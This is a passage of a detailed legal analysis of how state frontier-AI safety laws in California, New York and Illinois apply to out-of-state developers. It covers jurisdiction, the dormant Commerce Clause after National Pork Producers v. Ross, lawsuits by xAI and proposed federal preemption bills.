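The RAISE Act, like the antitrust statute, is part of the General Business Law. *Limits on Extraterritorial Reach of State Law* (2012), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, expected the reasoning to matter beyond antitrust. But section 1425 already settles most of what the antitrust statute left open. The presumption will matter mainly when a developer's link to New York is accidental, as with the Buffalo hospital. A court could then read the clause as requiring the developer itself to have some connection with the state.

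Illinois has the strictest test, under which the events behind a dispute must have happened "primarily and substantially" in the state. The Illinois Appellate Court quoted that wording in *Landau v. CNA* from *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), in which policyholders across the country sued an Illinois insurer for specifying cheap replacement parts for their cars. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out a judgment of more than $1 billion in *Avery*, holding that the state's Consumer Fraud Act didn't protect policyholders whose cars had been assessed and repaired elsewhere, although the company had designed the practice at its Illinois headquarters. A federal court in Chicago used the test to dismiss a nonresident's claim over dealings with Hyatt's website, according to Internet Cases' *State consumer fraud action unavailable to nonresident website user*. In another case, the Illinois Appellate Court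 refused to apply the Act to contracts made and performed in Florida, even though the contracts chose Illinois law.

If an Illinois court applied "primarily" to a developer's whole business, the Illinois Act would cover almost nobody. Illinois has less than 4% of the country's population, so a model sold nationwide never operates primarily there. A court is unlikely to think lawmakers intended that result. It could instead apply the test to each transaction, and supplying a model to a customer in Peoria happens substantially in Illinois. It could also read "in part" in Section 18 as a sign that lawmakers wanted a lower threshold. Still, a company with a weak connection to the state has a better defence in Illinois than in New York, and that defence matters more in Illinois because of the audit.

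### Getting the company into court

Even if an act covers a company, the attorney general can enforce it only in a court that has power over the company, known as personal jurisdiction. A company can be sued on any claim in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. In any other state, the company must have deliberately done business there, and the claim must arise from or relate to that business.

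How this applies to online businesses is still disputed. The most important recent decision is *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), from the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Brandon Briskin bought sportswear on his phone while in California. Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, allegedly knew the phone was there, put tracking software on it, and used the data to build a profile of him. Earlier rulings in the case had refused jurisdiction, partly because Shopify treated California like everywhere else. An eleven-judge panel reversed them, with one judge dissenting. It held that a company can aim its conduct at California without singling the state out, as long as the contact is the company's own choice and not an accident.

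A laboratory that sells access to a model is easier to reach than Shopify was, because it has contracts with its customers and usually knows their billing addresses. If the laboratory failed to publish a report due before those sales, a claim over that failure would also relate closely to them.

A single sale into a state can be enough to give it jurisdiction over the seller. In *NBA Properties v. HANWJH* (2022), the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld Illinois jurisdiction over a Chinese online shop that had offered to ship to the state and had sold one pair of basketball shorts there, to an investigator for the trademark owner. But in *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused New Jersey jurisdiction over a British company whose machine an independent distributor had sold to a local factory. The cases differ in who made the contact with the state. A laboratory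 that sells directly to someone in Illinois has chosen to deal with Illinois. If its Texas customer builds the model into an app that someone in Illinois downloads, the laboratory can argue that the customer made that choice.

### Five hard cases

In the table, each developer has trained a frontier model outside the three states and has no other link to them.

| Link | California | New York | Illinois |
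|---|---|---|---|
| A Texas company sells access to one New York customer | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A North Carolina bank's model, used only by staff in Manhattan | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A company serves its model from an Illinois data centre to customers in Texas | Not covered | Not covered | Disclosure statement due; other duties probably apply |
| A Texas company posts open weights, and Californians download them | Probably covered, but jurisdiction is doubtful | Not covered unless someone there downloads or runs the model | Not covered unless someone there downloads or runs the model |
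| A Chinese company sells access in all three states | Covered, but fines are hard to collect | Covered, but fines are hard to collect | Probably covered, but fines are hard to collect |

With **one New York customer**, the Texas company has made its model available to a third party, and one is enough under the definition of "deploy". The company's best argument is that it deployed the model in Texas, where its servers are, and that a single customer is too slight a link. The words "in part" make that argument hard to sustain. New York's courts can also hear claims that arise from a company's contract to supply goods or services in the state, wherever the contract was made, and one contract can be enough. If the customer pays $50,000 a year and the company is a large frontier developer, that contract would require the company to give New York a framework, a disclosure statement and a share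 of the new office's costs, so it might reasonably decide to give up the customer.

**The Manhattan office** is a close case. The bank hasn't deployed its model, since its employees aren't third parties, and it developed the model elsewhere. The act therefore reaches the bank only if the model is "operating" in New York when the chips are in North Carolina and only the questions and answers cross the state line. The bank could argue that the act's definition of catastrophic risk lists "use" separately, while section 1425 doesn't mention it. The bill's history explains the omission. New York's first bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, and DLA Piper's summary shows that the version signed in December 2025 already had the same scope wording. Lawmakers later limited deployment to third parties but left the scope clause alone. They also kept the duties on internal models, and it would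 be strange if a company could avoid those duties by putting its servers in another state. A court would probably find that a model that a Manhattan office relies on every day operates partly in New York. Jurisdiction is easy to establish because the bank has an office there.

DLA Piper thought it unclear whether any developer would fall under New York's law but not California's. The bank would, though its position in California might change if it opened an office in San Francisco. An employee who opens the model on a laptop while changing planes there should make no difference. In *Sullivan*, the California court allowed for that conclusion by distinguishing whole days of work from brief visits.

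**The Illinois data centre** connects the model to the state only through its machines. If the company rents them and runs the model itself, it operates the model partly in Illinois and must file a disclosure statement there. The company would argue that nobody in Illinois uses the model, so under *Avery* the important events happen in Texas. That argument has some force against the audit and framework requirements, whose sections don't specify a territory, but not against Section 18.

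Jurisdiction depends partly on whether the company knew where the machines were. In *MacDermid v. Deiter* (2012), a federal appeals court let Connecticut courts hear a claim against a woman in Canada who had taken files from her employer's servers, because she knew the servers were in Connecticut. A company that signs a contract for a data centre near Chicago is in a similar position. An Illinois court should hesitate to claim jurisdiction if the company's cloud provider moved the work there overnight to balance the load, because the company did not choose the location. The cloud provider doesn't become a frontier developer by hosting the model, but its choice of data centre could bring its customer under Illinois law. A developer that wants to avoid this can specify locations in its contract.

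A company that releases a model with **open weights** may be covered by California's law but hard to sue there. Posting the weights makes the model available for copying and modification, and some of the people who copy it are in California, so the company has probably deployed it there. But a state attorney general who sues under state law normally has to do so in state court, where *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002) is binding and *Briskin* is not. In *Pavlovich*, the California Supreme Court refused, by four votes to three, to allow jurisdiction over a Texas man who had helped post DVD-copying software online. He knew the software might hurt the film industry, but the site was passive and nobody had shown that any Californian had downloaded the program.

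A company that posts weights and does nothing else can rely on *Pavlovich*. Its argument weakens if it requires users to register and accept a licence, records where they are, or also sells a hosted version to Californians. Companies that spend $140 million on a model usually plan to earn money from it, so most commercial developers would probably lose this argument, though a university or foundation might win it.

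**The Chinese developer** has the same duties as an American one if it sells access in the three states. *Global Reinsurance* doesn't exempt it, because the sales are deliberate and New York's act expressly states its scope. Jurisdiction in Illinois is no harder to establish over the developer than it was over the seller of the basketball shorts. The developer's practical protection is that courts rarely enforce another country's fines, so a state could collect only from assets or payments it can reach in the United States. If the company only posts weights in China and Americans download them, the argument for jurisdiction is also weaker, and the state may have no effective way to make it publish anything.

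### Blocking a state

A company can avoid most of these links if it is willing to give up their benefits. The bank could use a simple network rule to block its Manhattan office from using the model. It would also have to check for engineers in New York, since their work would count as development there, and for rented machines in New York or Illinois. If it has no staff in the three states, it has no access to block and can train a model of any size for internal use without having to produce a document for any of them.

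The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a national standard because it expects developers to deploy their models in those states and nationwide. About a fifth of Americans live in the three states, and few companies would give up that many customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that uses its model only internally, because it has no customers for the model.

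Blocking would also help a company in court. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018), a federal appeals court allowed a case in Maine against a German software service with 156 American customers. The judges took the company's American sales, and its failure to block American users when it could have, as evidence that it meant to serve the American market. A company that refuses New York billing addresses, blocks New York connections and makes business customers promise not to use the model there has good evidence that it does not mean to serve the New York market.

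Someone in Albany can get around a block on New York users by disguising their connection as coming from Ohio, and on a literal reading of section 1425 the model would then be operating partly in New York. A court would probably disregard users who evaded a serious block, but not if the company knew that thousands of its customers were evading it. Blocking customers also doesn't change where a model was developed, so if engineers in Brooklyn helped to build it, it remains a model developed partly in New York.

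A developer that releases open weights can use only the licence to exclude users in a particular place. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withholds rights from people and companies based in the European Union. A similar clause for New York would help the developer contest jurisdiction by showing that it wasn't seeking business there, but it wouldn't stop anyone in the state from running a copy.

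## Whether the Constitution lets a state reach that far

A company that would rather keep its New York customers can argue that New York has no power to regulate it in the first place. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. It doesn't expressly stop the states from regulating that commerce too, but the Supreme Court has long inferred limits on them, which apply even where Congress has passed no law. These limits make up the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo that the law firm wrote for an industry group, divides them into three principles:

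- **Discrimination.** A state may not favour its own businesses over competitors from elsewhere.
- **Extraterritoriality.** A state may not directly control business that takes place entirely in other states.
- **Excessive burden.** Even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

The ban on discrimination is the core of the doctrine, but it poses little threat to the frontier laws, because they treat a laboratory in Brooklyn and one in Texas alike. New York's and Illinois's laws will fall mostly on out-of-state companies, since few large laboratories have their headquarters in either state, but that alone isn't discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners running petrol stations in Maryland, although every refiner it affected came from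 another state.

New York's exemption for academic research does look discriminatory, because it covers only the state's own universities. A university elsewhere that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers could complain of unequal treatment, and the Supreme Court held in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) that the doctrine protects non-profit organisations too. But a court would probably respond by widening the exemption or removing it, and neither change would exempt a bank from the law.

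The burden test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown in the state to carry its name, so it ordered a grower to pack them there instead of 31 miles away in California, where it had been packing them. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant. The Court struck down the order because protecting the reputation of Arizona's melons didn't justify that cost.

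### From *Edgar* to *Ross*

The principle against controlling business in other states has a more complicated history. *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) concerned an Illinois law that required anyone bidding to take over certain companies to register the bid with the state and wait 20 days. It also let an official block bids that seemed unfair, and it could apply even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. The Supreme Court struck the law down. The majority relied on *Pike*, and only four justices condemned the law for directly regulating share sales between people outside Illinois.

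*Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) concerned a Connecticut law requiring brewers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in the neighbouring states. A brewer that had posted its Connecticut price for the month couldn't then cut its price in Massachusetts. The Court held that the "practical effect" of the law was to control prices elsewhere. It also told judges to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

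Companies read the words "practical effect" as a general rule against state laws that change how people do business in other states. Pork producers asked the Supreme Court to adopt that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork but produce hardly any of it, so farms in other states would do nearly all the rebuilding needed to comply. The producers estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by about 9%.

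All nine justices rejected the producers' rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, reinterpreted *Healy* as a discrimination case, in which Connecticut had controlled its neighbours' prices to benefit its own consumers. He reasoned that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere in a national market, and that a company that chooses to sell in a state must normally follow that state's rules. In a footnote, he preserved *Edgar* for laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State". The pork producers hadn't claimed that Proposition 12 did this.

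The justices split over *Pike*:

| Justices | Could a court weigh this law's costs against its benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Should the case continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | No |
| Barrett | No | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six justices were willing to weigh the law's costs and benefits, and five thought the alleged burden was substantial. The producers lost because only four took both positions. So the *Pike* balancing test survives, and a future challenger with better evidence of a burden could persuade justices who voted for California.

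Justice Antonin Scalia had already complained in 1988 that balancing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy", a remark Denning (2023) recalls in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, an account of the decision. The Court also did not settle how far a state may go in using sales bans to impose its values. The justices debated but left open the question that gives the law firm Venable's *Could Texas Ban the Sale of Union-Made Goods?* (2023) its title.

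### The case against the frontier laws

The usual argument against state regulation of frontier models runs like this:

1. Companies train the models outside the state.
2. A company can't practically train a separate model for each state.
3. One state's rule therefore governs the model everywhere.
4. A state law with that effect is unconstitutional.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier made a large part of this argument on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. He argued that a farmer can build separate pens for the pigs that will feed Californians, but a laboratory can't afford 50 training runs, so any change it makes to satisfy one state reaches everyone. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, also distinguishes AI from pork. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests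 in AI companies, argues that recent state proposals impose costs across the country that far outweigh their benefits within the state.

The argument that training happens out of state is weak in California. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed against Colorado over a different AI law, lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies headquartered in California. Their chips may be in Texas or Tennessee, but many of the people who design the training are Californians. New York and Illinois have a weaker claim to regulate the training. But a laboratory that sells access to its model in Chicago does business there wherever it trained the model, just as an Iowa farmer does business in California by selling pork there.

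The three frontier laws don't tell a company how to build its model. They require it to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor, and it can do all of that with a single model. Frazier is right that separate models would be expensive, since 50 training runs of 10^26 operations at $140 million each would cost $7 billion. But that argument would have been stronger against the first version of New York's law, which banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. It was also stronger against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, because xAI said it might have to retrain Grok to comply.

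Even where a state wants a model to behave differently, a company that runs its own model can often avoid retraining it by filtering answers for users in that state or serving them a lightly fine-tuned version. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog criticises the Trump administration's legal strategy for relying on the outdated assumption that technology must be uniform, when modern platforms can adapt their services to each state's rules. The Texas Law Review article *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* considers what the pork decision means for online companies that can locate their users.

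One state's rule does govern some conduct elsewhere. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, which covers the model as a whole, so New York could fine a Texas company for skipping a promised test in Texas. That goes further than the word "disclosure" suggests. However, the company chose what to promise, and it can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. The duty isn't very different from long-standing state rules that punish companies for misleading customers about what happens in a distant factory.

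*Ross* rejected the claim that such effects make a law unconstitutional. In that case, California changed how farmers in Iowa housed their animals, at considerable cost, and won. If a state may do that, it can probably require an Iowa laboratory that sells to its residents to publish a safety plan. Even the industry's lawyers don't claim that the doctrine rules out all state regulation. The introduction to a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, an interview with three appellate lawyers, calls the doctrine a guide to good AI governance that leaves room for both Congress and the states. Frazier acknowledged in testimony to a House committee that scholars have doubts about the extraterritoriality doctrine.

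### What *Ross* left for challengers

The most useful ruling for a challenger since *Ross* is the Eighth Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). Minnesota had banned excessive price increases on generic drugs that reached consumers in the state. The ban applied only to manufacturers, most of which sold to wholesalers in other states that then supplied Minnesota. The federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the law because Minnesota was controlling the price of sales between companies outside the state. According to Mondaq's *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law*, the appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states had reached the same conclusion in 2018, before *Ross*, about a similar law.

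The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes *Ellison* as one of the first major appellate decisions on extraterritoriality since *Ross*. Minnesota asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The case ended that November in a final judgment that both sides had agreed to.

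*Ellison* is hard to reconcile with Gorsuch's account of *Healy* as a discrimination case, since Minnesota treated all manufacturers alike. It also doesn't bind the federal courts in California, New York or Illinois. But it shows that some judges still distinguish a law that affects out-of-state business from one that sets the terms of an out-of-state sale.

Suppose a Texas laboratory sells access to its model to an Ohio software company, which builds it into an app that New Yorkers use. The model then operates partly in New York. The laboratory could argue that New York, like Minnesota, is regulating a sale between two outsiders because of what the buyer did next. But the two states' laws are only partly alike, because New York requires the laboratory to produce documents and doesn't set the price or any other term of its contract with the software company. To accept the laboratory's argument,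 a court would have to extend *Ellison* well beyond prices.

Challengers in Illinois can also cite *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), in which the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin struck down parts of an Indiana law that told out-of-state makers of e-cigarette liquid how to secure and clean their factories. A Texas laboratory could compare this with the Illinois Act, under which an auditor examines its internal controls in Texas. But Indiana set the standards itself, while the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. *Legato Vapors* may also no longer hold after *Ross*, because Indiana regulated distant factories much as California regulated distant pig farms, by deciding which products could be sold locally.

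Under *Pike*, the challenger must first show a substantial burden. Suppose the frameworks, filings and Illinois audit cost the North Carolina bank $5 million a year. That is about 3% of the $168 million it spent on training and 0.025% of its annual revenue. Established laboratories would probably have lower extra costs, because the stricter state bills failed and, as CSIS found, the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does. A company's own costs also don't by themselves show a burden on trade between states, so the challenger would need evidence that companies were withholding models from some states or that the laws were shifting business from outside firms to local ones.

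The benefits are harder to measure. xAI called the benefits of Colorado's law speculative, noting that legislators had made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination. California's TFAIA does include findings on catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how much a published framework reduces that risk. If the laws cost the industry $20 million a year, they would pay for themselves by lowering the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 points. No judge could determine whether they do either, and that uncertainty favours the states because the challenger has to show that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

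### Conflicting rules

Industry critics often object more to the combined effect of the laws than to any single one. The Justice Department warned of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in the January 2026 memo that set up its AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws.

The classic example of such a conflict also comes from Illinois, which in the 1950s required lorries to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver couldn't lawfully cross both states without stopping to change them, and in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. xAI drew on this reasoning when it compared AI systems to railways, highways and the internet. It cited a 1999 federal appeals court decision that blocked New Mexico's restrictions on online material harmful to children, partly because the internet needed consistent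 national rules.

The frontier laws don't conflict with one another as state mudguard laws once did. A company can comply with all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours (or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent), describing its safety practices in the detail that New York requires, and hiring an auditor for Illinois. None of the states forbids anything that another requires. California's AB 1 would cover more companies if it passed, but a company can follow a stricter rule in one state and still comply with a looser one in another.

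If all 50 states copied the Illinois Act, a large developer would file 50 disclosure statements a year, report each incident to dozens of agencies and pay a share of 50 programmes' costs. It might also need 50 versions of the audit report if states set different requirements for auditors. At some point this could become the substantial burden that *Pike* requires, although companies already deal with 50 sets of rules on tax, employment and insurance. A true conflict would require incompatible duties, such as one state ordering developers to publish security details that another ordered them to keep secret.

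For now, the patchwork argument is much weaker because the three laws are worded almost identically. It might become stronger if other states chose different definitions of a frontier model, or if courts disagreed about whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the original developer's compute as its own. But even then the bank could comply everywhere by following the broadest definition.

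### A bank with no link to the state

A state has a much weaker case for regulating a company that has no connection to it. Suppose the bank trains a frontier model in Charlotte and only staff in North Carolina use it. New York's act excludes this model, but California's has no territorial limit, and neither do most of the duties in the Illinois Act. If the attorney general of California or Illinois demanded a safety framework, the bank could rely directly on the footnote in *Ross*. The state would be regulating a North Carolina company's conduct in North Carolina, with no sale, user or machine connecting the company to the state making the demand.

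The attorney general might reply that an escaped or stolen model could be used to attack Los Angeles. A state can punish people for acts elsewhere that are meant to cause harm within its borders and do so. But the bank has harmed nobody in California, and if the possibility of harm were enough, every state could regulate every chemical plant and power station in the country. A court would probably avoid the constitutional problem by interpreting the act as not covering the bank. If the wording didn't allow that, the court would probably bar the state from applying the act to the bank but leave it otherwise in force, much as the courts in *Ellison* protected certain out-of-state manufacturers without striking down Minnesota's law.

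The bank would still have an argument if the Supreme Court abandoned the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI also relied on the equal sovereignty of the states and on due process in its Colorado complaint. In *Ross*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that state economic regulation might raise questions under three other clauses, which the Federalist Society's summary lists as the Import-Export, Privileges and Immunities, and Full Faith and Credit Clauses. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that debate over AI laws has paid too little attention to these limits.

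The answer is different if the bank has an office in Manhattan where staff use the model every day, because New York is then regulating activity within the state by a company that chose to do business there. New York could probably also require a report on an incident in Ohio involving the same model, because the same fault may also occur in Manhattan.

The Texas laboratory whose open weights a Buffalo hospital downloads falls between these cases. It has a strong argument that a stranger's download doesn't allow New York to demand a safety framework from it. That argument is weaker if the laboratory knowingly earned money from thousands of New Yorkers who used the model.

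### A cloud company told to screen its customers

None of the three laws requires cloud companies to check their customers, but SB 1047 would have, and a state could try again. SB 1047's duties on operators of computing clusters weren't limited to machines or customers in California. If the Washington State cloud company had rented chips in Iowa to the North Carolina bank, it would have had to collect the bank's identity and payment details and be able to shut down the bank's training run.

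This is much closer to *Edgar* than to *Ross*. Proposition 12 applies only to pork sold in California, so a farmer can still sell non-compliant pork in Texas. SB 1047 would have let California set conditions on a contract between two outsiders for machines in a third state. California could have argued that a large cloud company has many Californian customers and so isn't an outsider. But the bank's contract has nothing to do with those customers, and the reasoning in *Ellison* would also favour the cloud company.

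The duty would also have been harder to defend under *Pike*. Screening every large customer in the country and building a shutdown system for machines everywhere cost more than publishing a document. The local benefit would have been doubtful, because a customer could have avoided the checks by splitting a training run between two providers.

A legislature could remove most of the problem by limiting the duty to clusters in the state and to customers based there. Under *Ross*, it wouldn't matter much if a cloud company then found it simpler to check everyone. But the narrower law would miss the bank's training run in Iowa, and it would achieve little if many customers moved their training to other states. Only Congress can clearly impose customer checks on the whole country.

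### Lawsuits over state AI laws

No court appears to have ruled on a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law. xAI has brought the three most relevant suits, and only the one against Colorado raised the issue:

| Defendant | Law | Main claims | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Duties to prevent and disclose algorithmic discrimination | Free speech, dormant Commerce Clause, vagueness, equal protection | Court paused enforcement in April 2026; the state has since repealed the law |
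| California | AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Free speech, property rights, vagueness | Trial court refused to block the law; xAI appealed |
| Minnesota | Ban on AI tools that "nudify" images | Free speech | Trial court refused to block the law; an appeals court blocked it temporarily in October 2026 |

Colorado's law was easier to challenge than the frontier laws because it protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a hospital company with no presence in Colorado that used Grok in treating a visiting Coloradan. On xAI's reading, that single decision in another state could expose it to liability. New York's frontier law depends on where a model is developed, deployed or running, so it doesn't cover a Florida hospital's model just because the hospital treats a visiting New Yorker.

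The court paused enforcement at both sides' request, and xAI was to file again after Colorado wrote new rules or a new statute, according to HR Dive. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the original law by July 2026. The court therefore never heard the interstate commerce claims against that law.

The Justice Department didn't use the argument either when it joined the Colorado case in April 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) note in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint relied only on equal protection and didn't mention effects on other states. The omission is odd because the memo creating the AI Litigation Task Force lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for its challenges. In June, the Associated Press' *Trump tried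 to block state AI regulations* reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law. That report overlooks the Colorado intervention, though the department was joining a suit xAI had already started.

In Minnesota, the Justice Department filed a statement in August that supported xAI without asking the court to block the law. The department warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Another Justice Department task force coordinates enforcement against people who misuse AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

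These suits suggest that free speech challenges may threaten the frontier laws more than challenges based on interstate commerce. Requiring disclosure instead of safer models helps a state under the dormant Commerce Clause, but it lets companies object that the state is forcing them to speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as a model's release date and languages. But a company's assessment of catastrophic risk is partly opinion, and xAI made a similar point about Colorado's required statements on discrimination. The appeal over AB 2013 may give an early indication of how courts will treat this objection, since California is defending that law as serving an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

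It isn't clear who would sue over the frontier laws. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. OpenAI is now defending the case brought by the California Attorney General's Office, but it is headquartered in San Francisco, so it can hardly argue that California is reaching into another state. xAI has shown it is willing to sue, and it could make a better extraterritoriality argument against New York or Illinois than against California, where it has its head office. A bank outside all three states would have the strongest argument, but no such bank is known to have trained a frontier model.

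Anyone who wants to stop the New York and Illinois laws before 1 January 2027 has also waited a long time. New York's final text became law in March 2026 and Illinois's in July. In Minnesota, the trial judge refused to block the nudification law largely because xAI had waited about three months after it passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The appeals court later granted xAI a temporary block, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), so delay doesn't always prevent one. A company could also wait until a state tries to fine it and argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional.

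## Federal moves to replace the state laws

Congress could settle most of these constitutional disputes by passing a federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", a conflicting state law. A statute can preempt expressly, by listing what states may no longer regulate. It can also preempt by implication, if a company can't obey both laws or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency.

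An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It must be authorised by a statute or by the president's constitutional powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had neither when he ordered the seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. No statute lets a president cancel a state's AI law, so an order telling the North Carolina bank to ignore California's TFAIA would give the bank no defence in court.

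### What the White House has tried

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. It told the Justice Department to set up the task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. Such a standard would overlap with the frontier laws, but the commission regulates communications, and Congress probably gave it no power over a bank's safety framework. The order has no compute or revenue test, puts no duties on companies, and did not change the bank's duties under state law.

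In March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding framework of recommendations for Congress. It proposed barring states from regulating AI development, which it described as inherently interstate, but letting them keep their generally applicable laws. If Congress enacted that literally, most state duties on a bank that trains its own model would disappear, though the framework doesn't define "development".

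Congress had already rejected a blunter proposal, a ten-year pause on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise that would bar some state laws but replace them with federal duties modelled on those laws. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), runs to 269 pages and also covers schools, jobs and cybersecurity. In July they introduced its frontier provisions, heavily revised, as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

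Both proposals keep the states' compute threshold and their definition of a foundation model. They differ in how they sort developers into tiers.

| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Any revenue | More than $50 million in revenue last year | Any revenue |
| Upper tier | More than $500 million in revenue last year | More than $500 million in revenue last year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
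| Top tier | None | None | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Bank with $20 billion in revenue and one $168 million training run | Upper tier | Upper tier | Lower tier |
| Start-up with $30 million in annual revenue and the same model | Lower tier | Not covered | Lower tier |

The June draft would have been stricter for the bank than any state law. Every large frontier developer would have had to hire a federally licensed assessor, who would report every six months. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the assessor would also have judged whether the company's safety framework was good enough.

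The FRONTIER Act reserves those assessors for the top tier and would require little of the bank. The bank would not need a framework, an annual audit or a federal registration. If only its staff use the model, it would owe no transparency report either, because the bill defines deployment much as the states do. Its only duty would then be to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill defines these incidents more broadly than the states do, and includes an intruder's access to the weights even if nobody is hurt. It would also let the government fine a developer in the lowest tier up to $1 million for each day of a violation, whereas the states' main penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

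The bank could still move up a tier. The spending test covers fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training, and its threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, or 1.7% of the bank's revenue. The test is less clear for a cloud company that has trained its own frontier model, because it counts money "attributable to" AI development without specifying whose development. Data centres built for customers' training runs might therefore count too.

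Both bills also define "affiliate" badly. They cover control "through an intermediary" but omit the state laws' reference to direct control. Read literally, they would make a carmaker an affiliate of a laboratory it owned through a holding company but not of one it owned directly, a result Congress can hardly intend.

Neither bill makes clear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the compute used to train the original model. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same wording as Illinois, so counting only the company's own compute is probably the better reading here too. The June draft is even less clear, because its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention computing power. A regulator could argue that the bank's $70,000 tuning job "trained" a frontier model. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a client note from the law firm McGuireWoods, advised that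 the draft's frontier requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily operations. That is right for companies that only use a model, but less certain for those that change its weights.

### Where development ends and use begins

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws of general application and regulated anything that happens once a model is deployed.

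In-house training counts as development, and so does fine-tuning, because the draft defines anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the tuned version. That definition applies only to the preemption section, so it would have protected the bank's $70,000 fine-tuning job from state rules without clearly bringing the job under the federal ones.

The draft probably wouldn't preempt state law on use of the model by the bank's own staff, because it defines "deploy" more broadly for preemption than for the federal duties. Under the federal duties, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. For preemption, making it available "for use" is enough, and the definition doesn't mention third parties. Once the bank lets its staff use the model, a state could argue that the model is deployed and that state law applies from then on.

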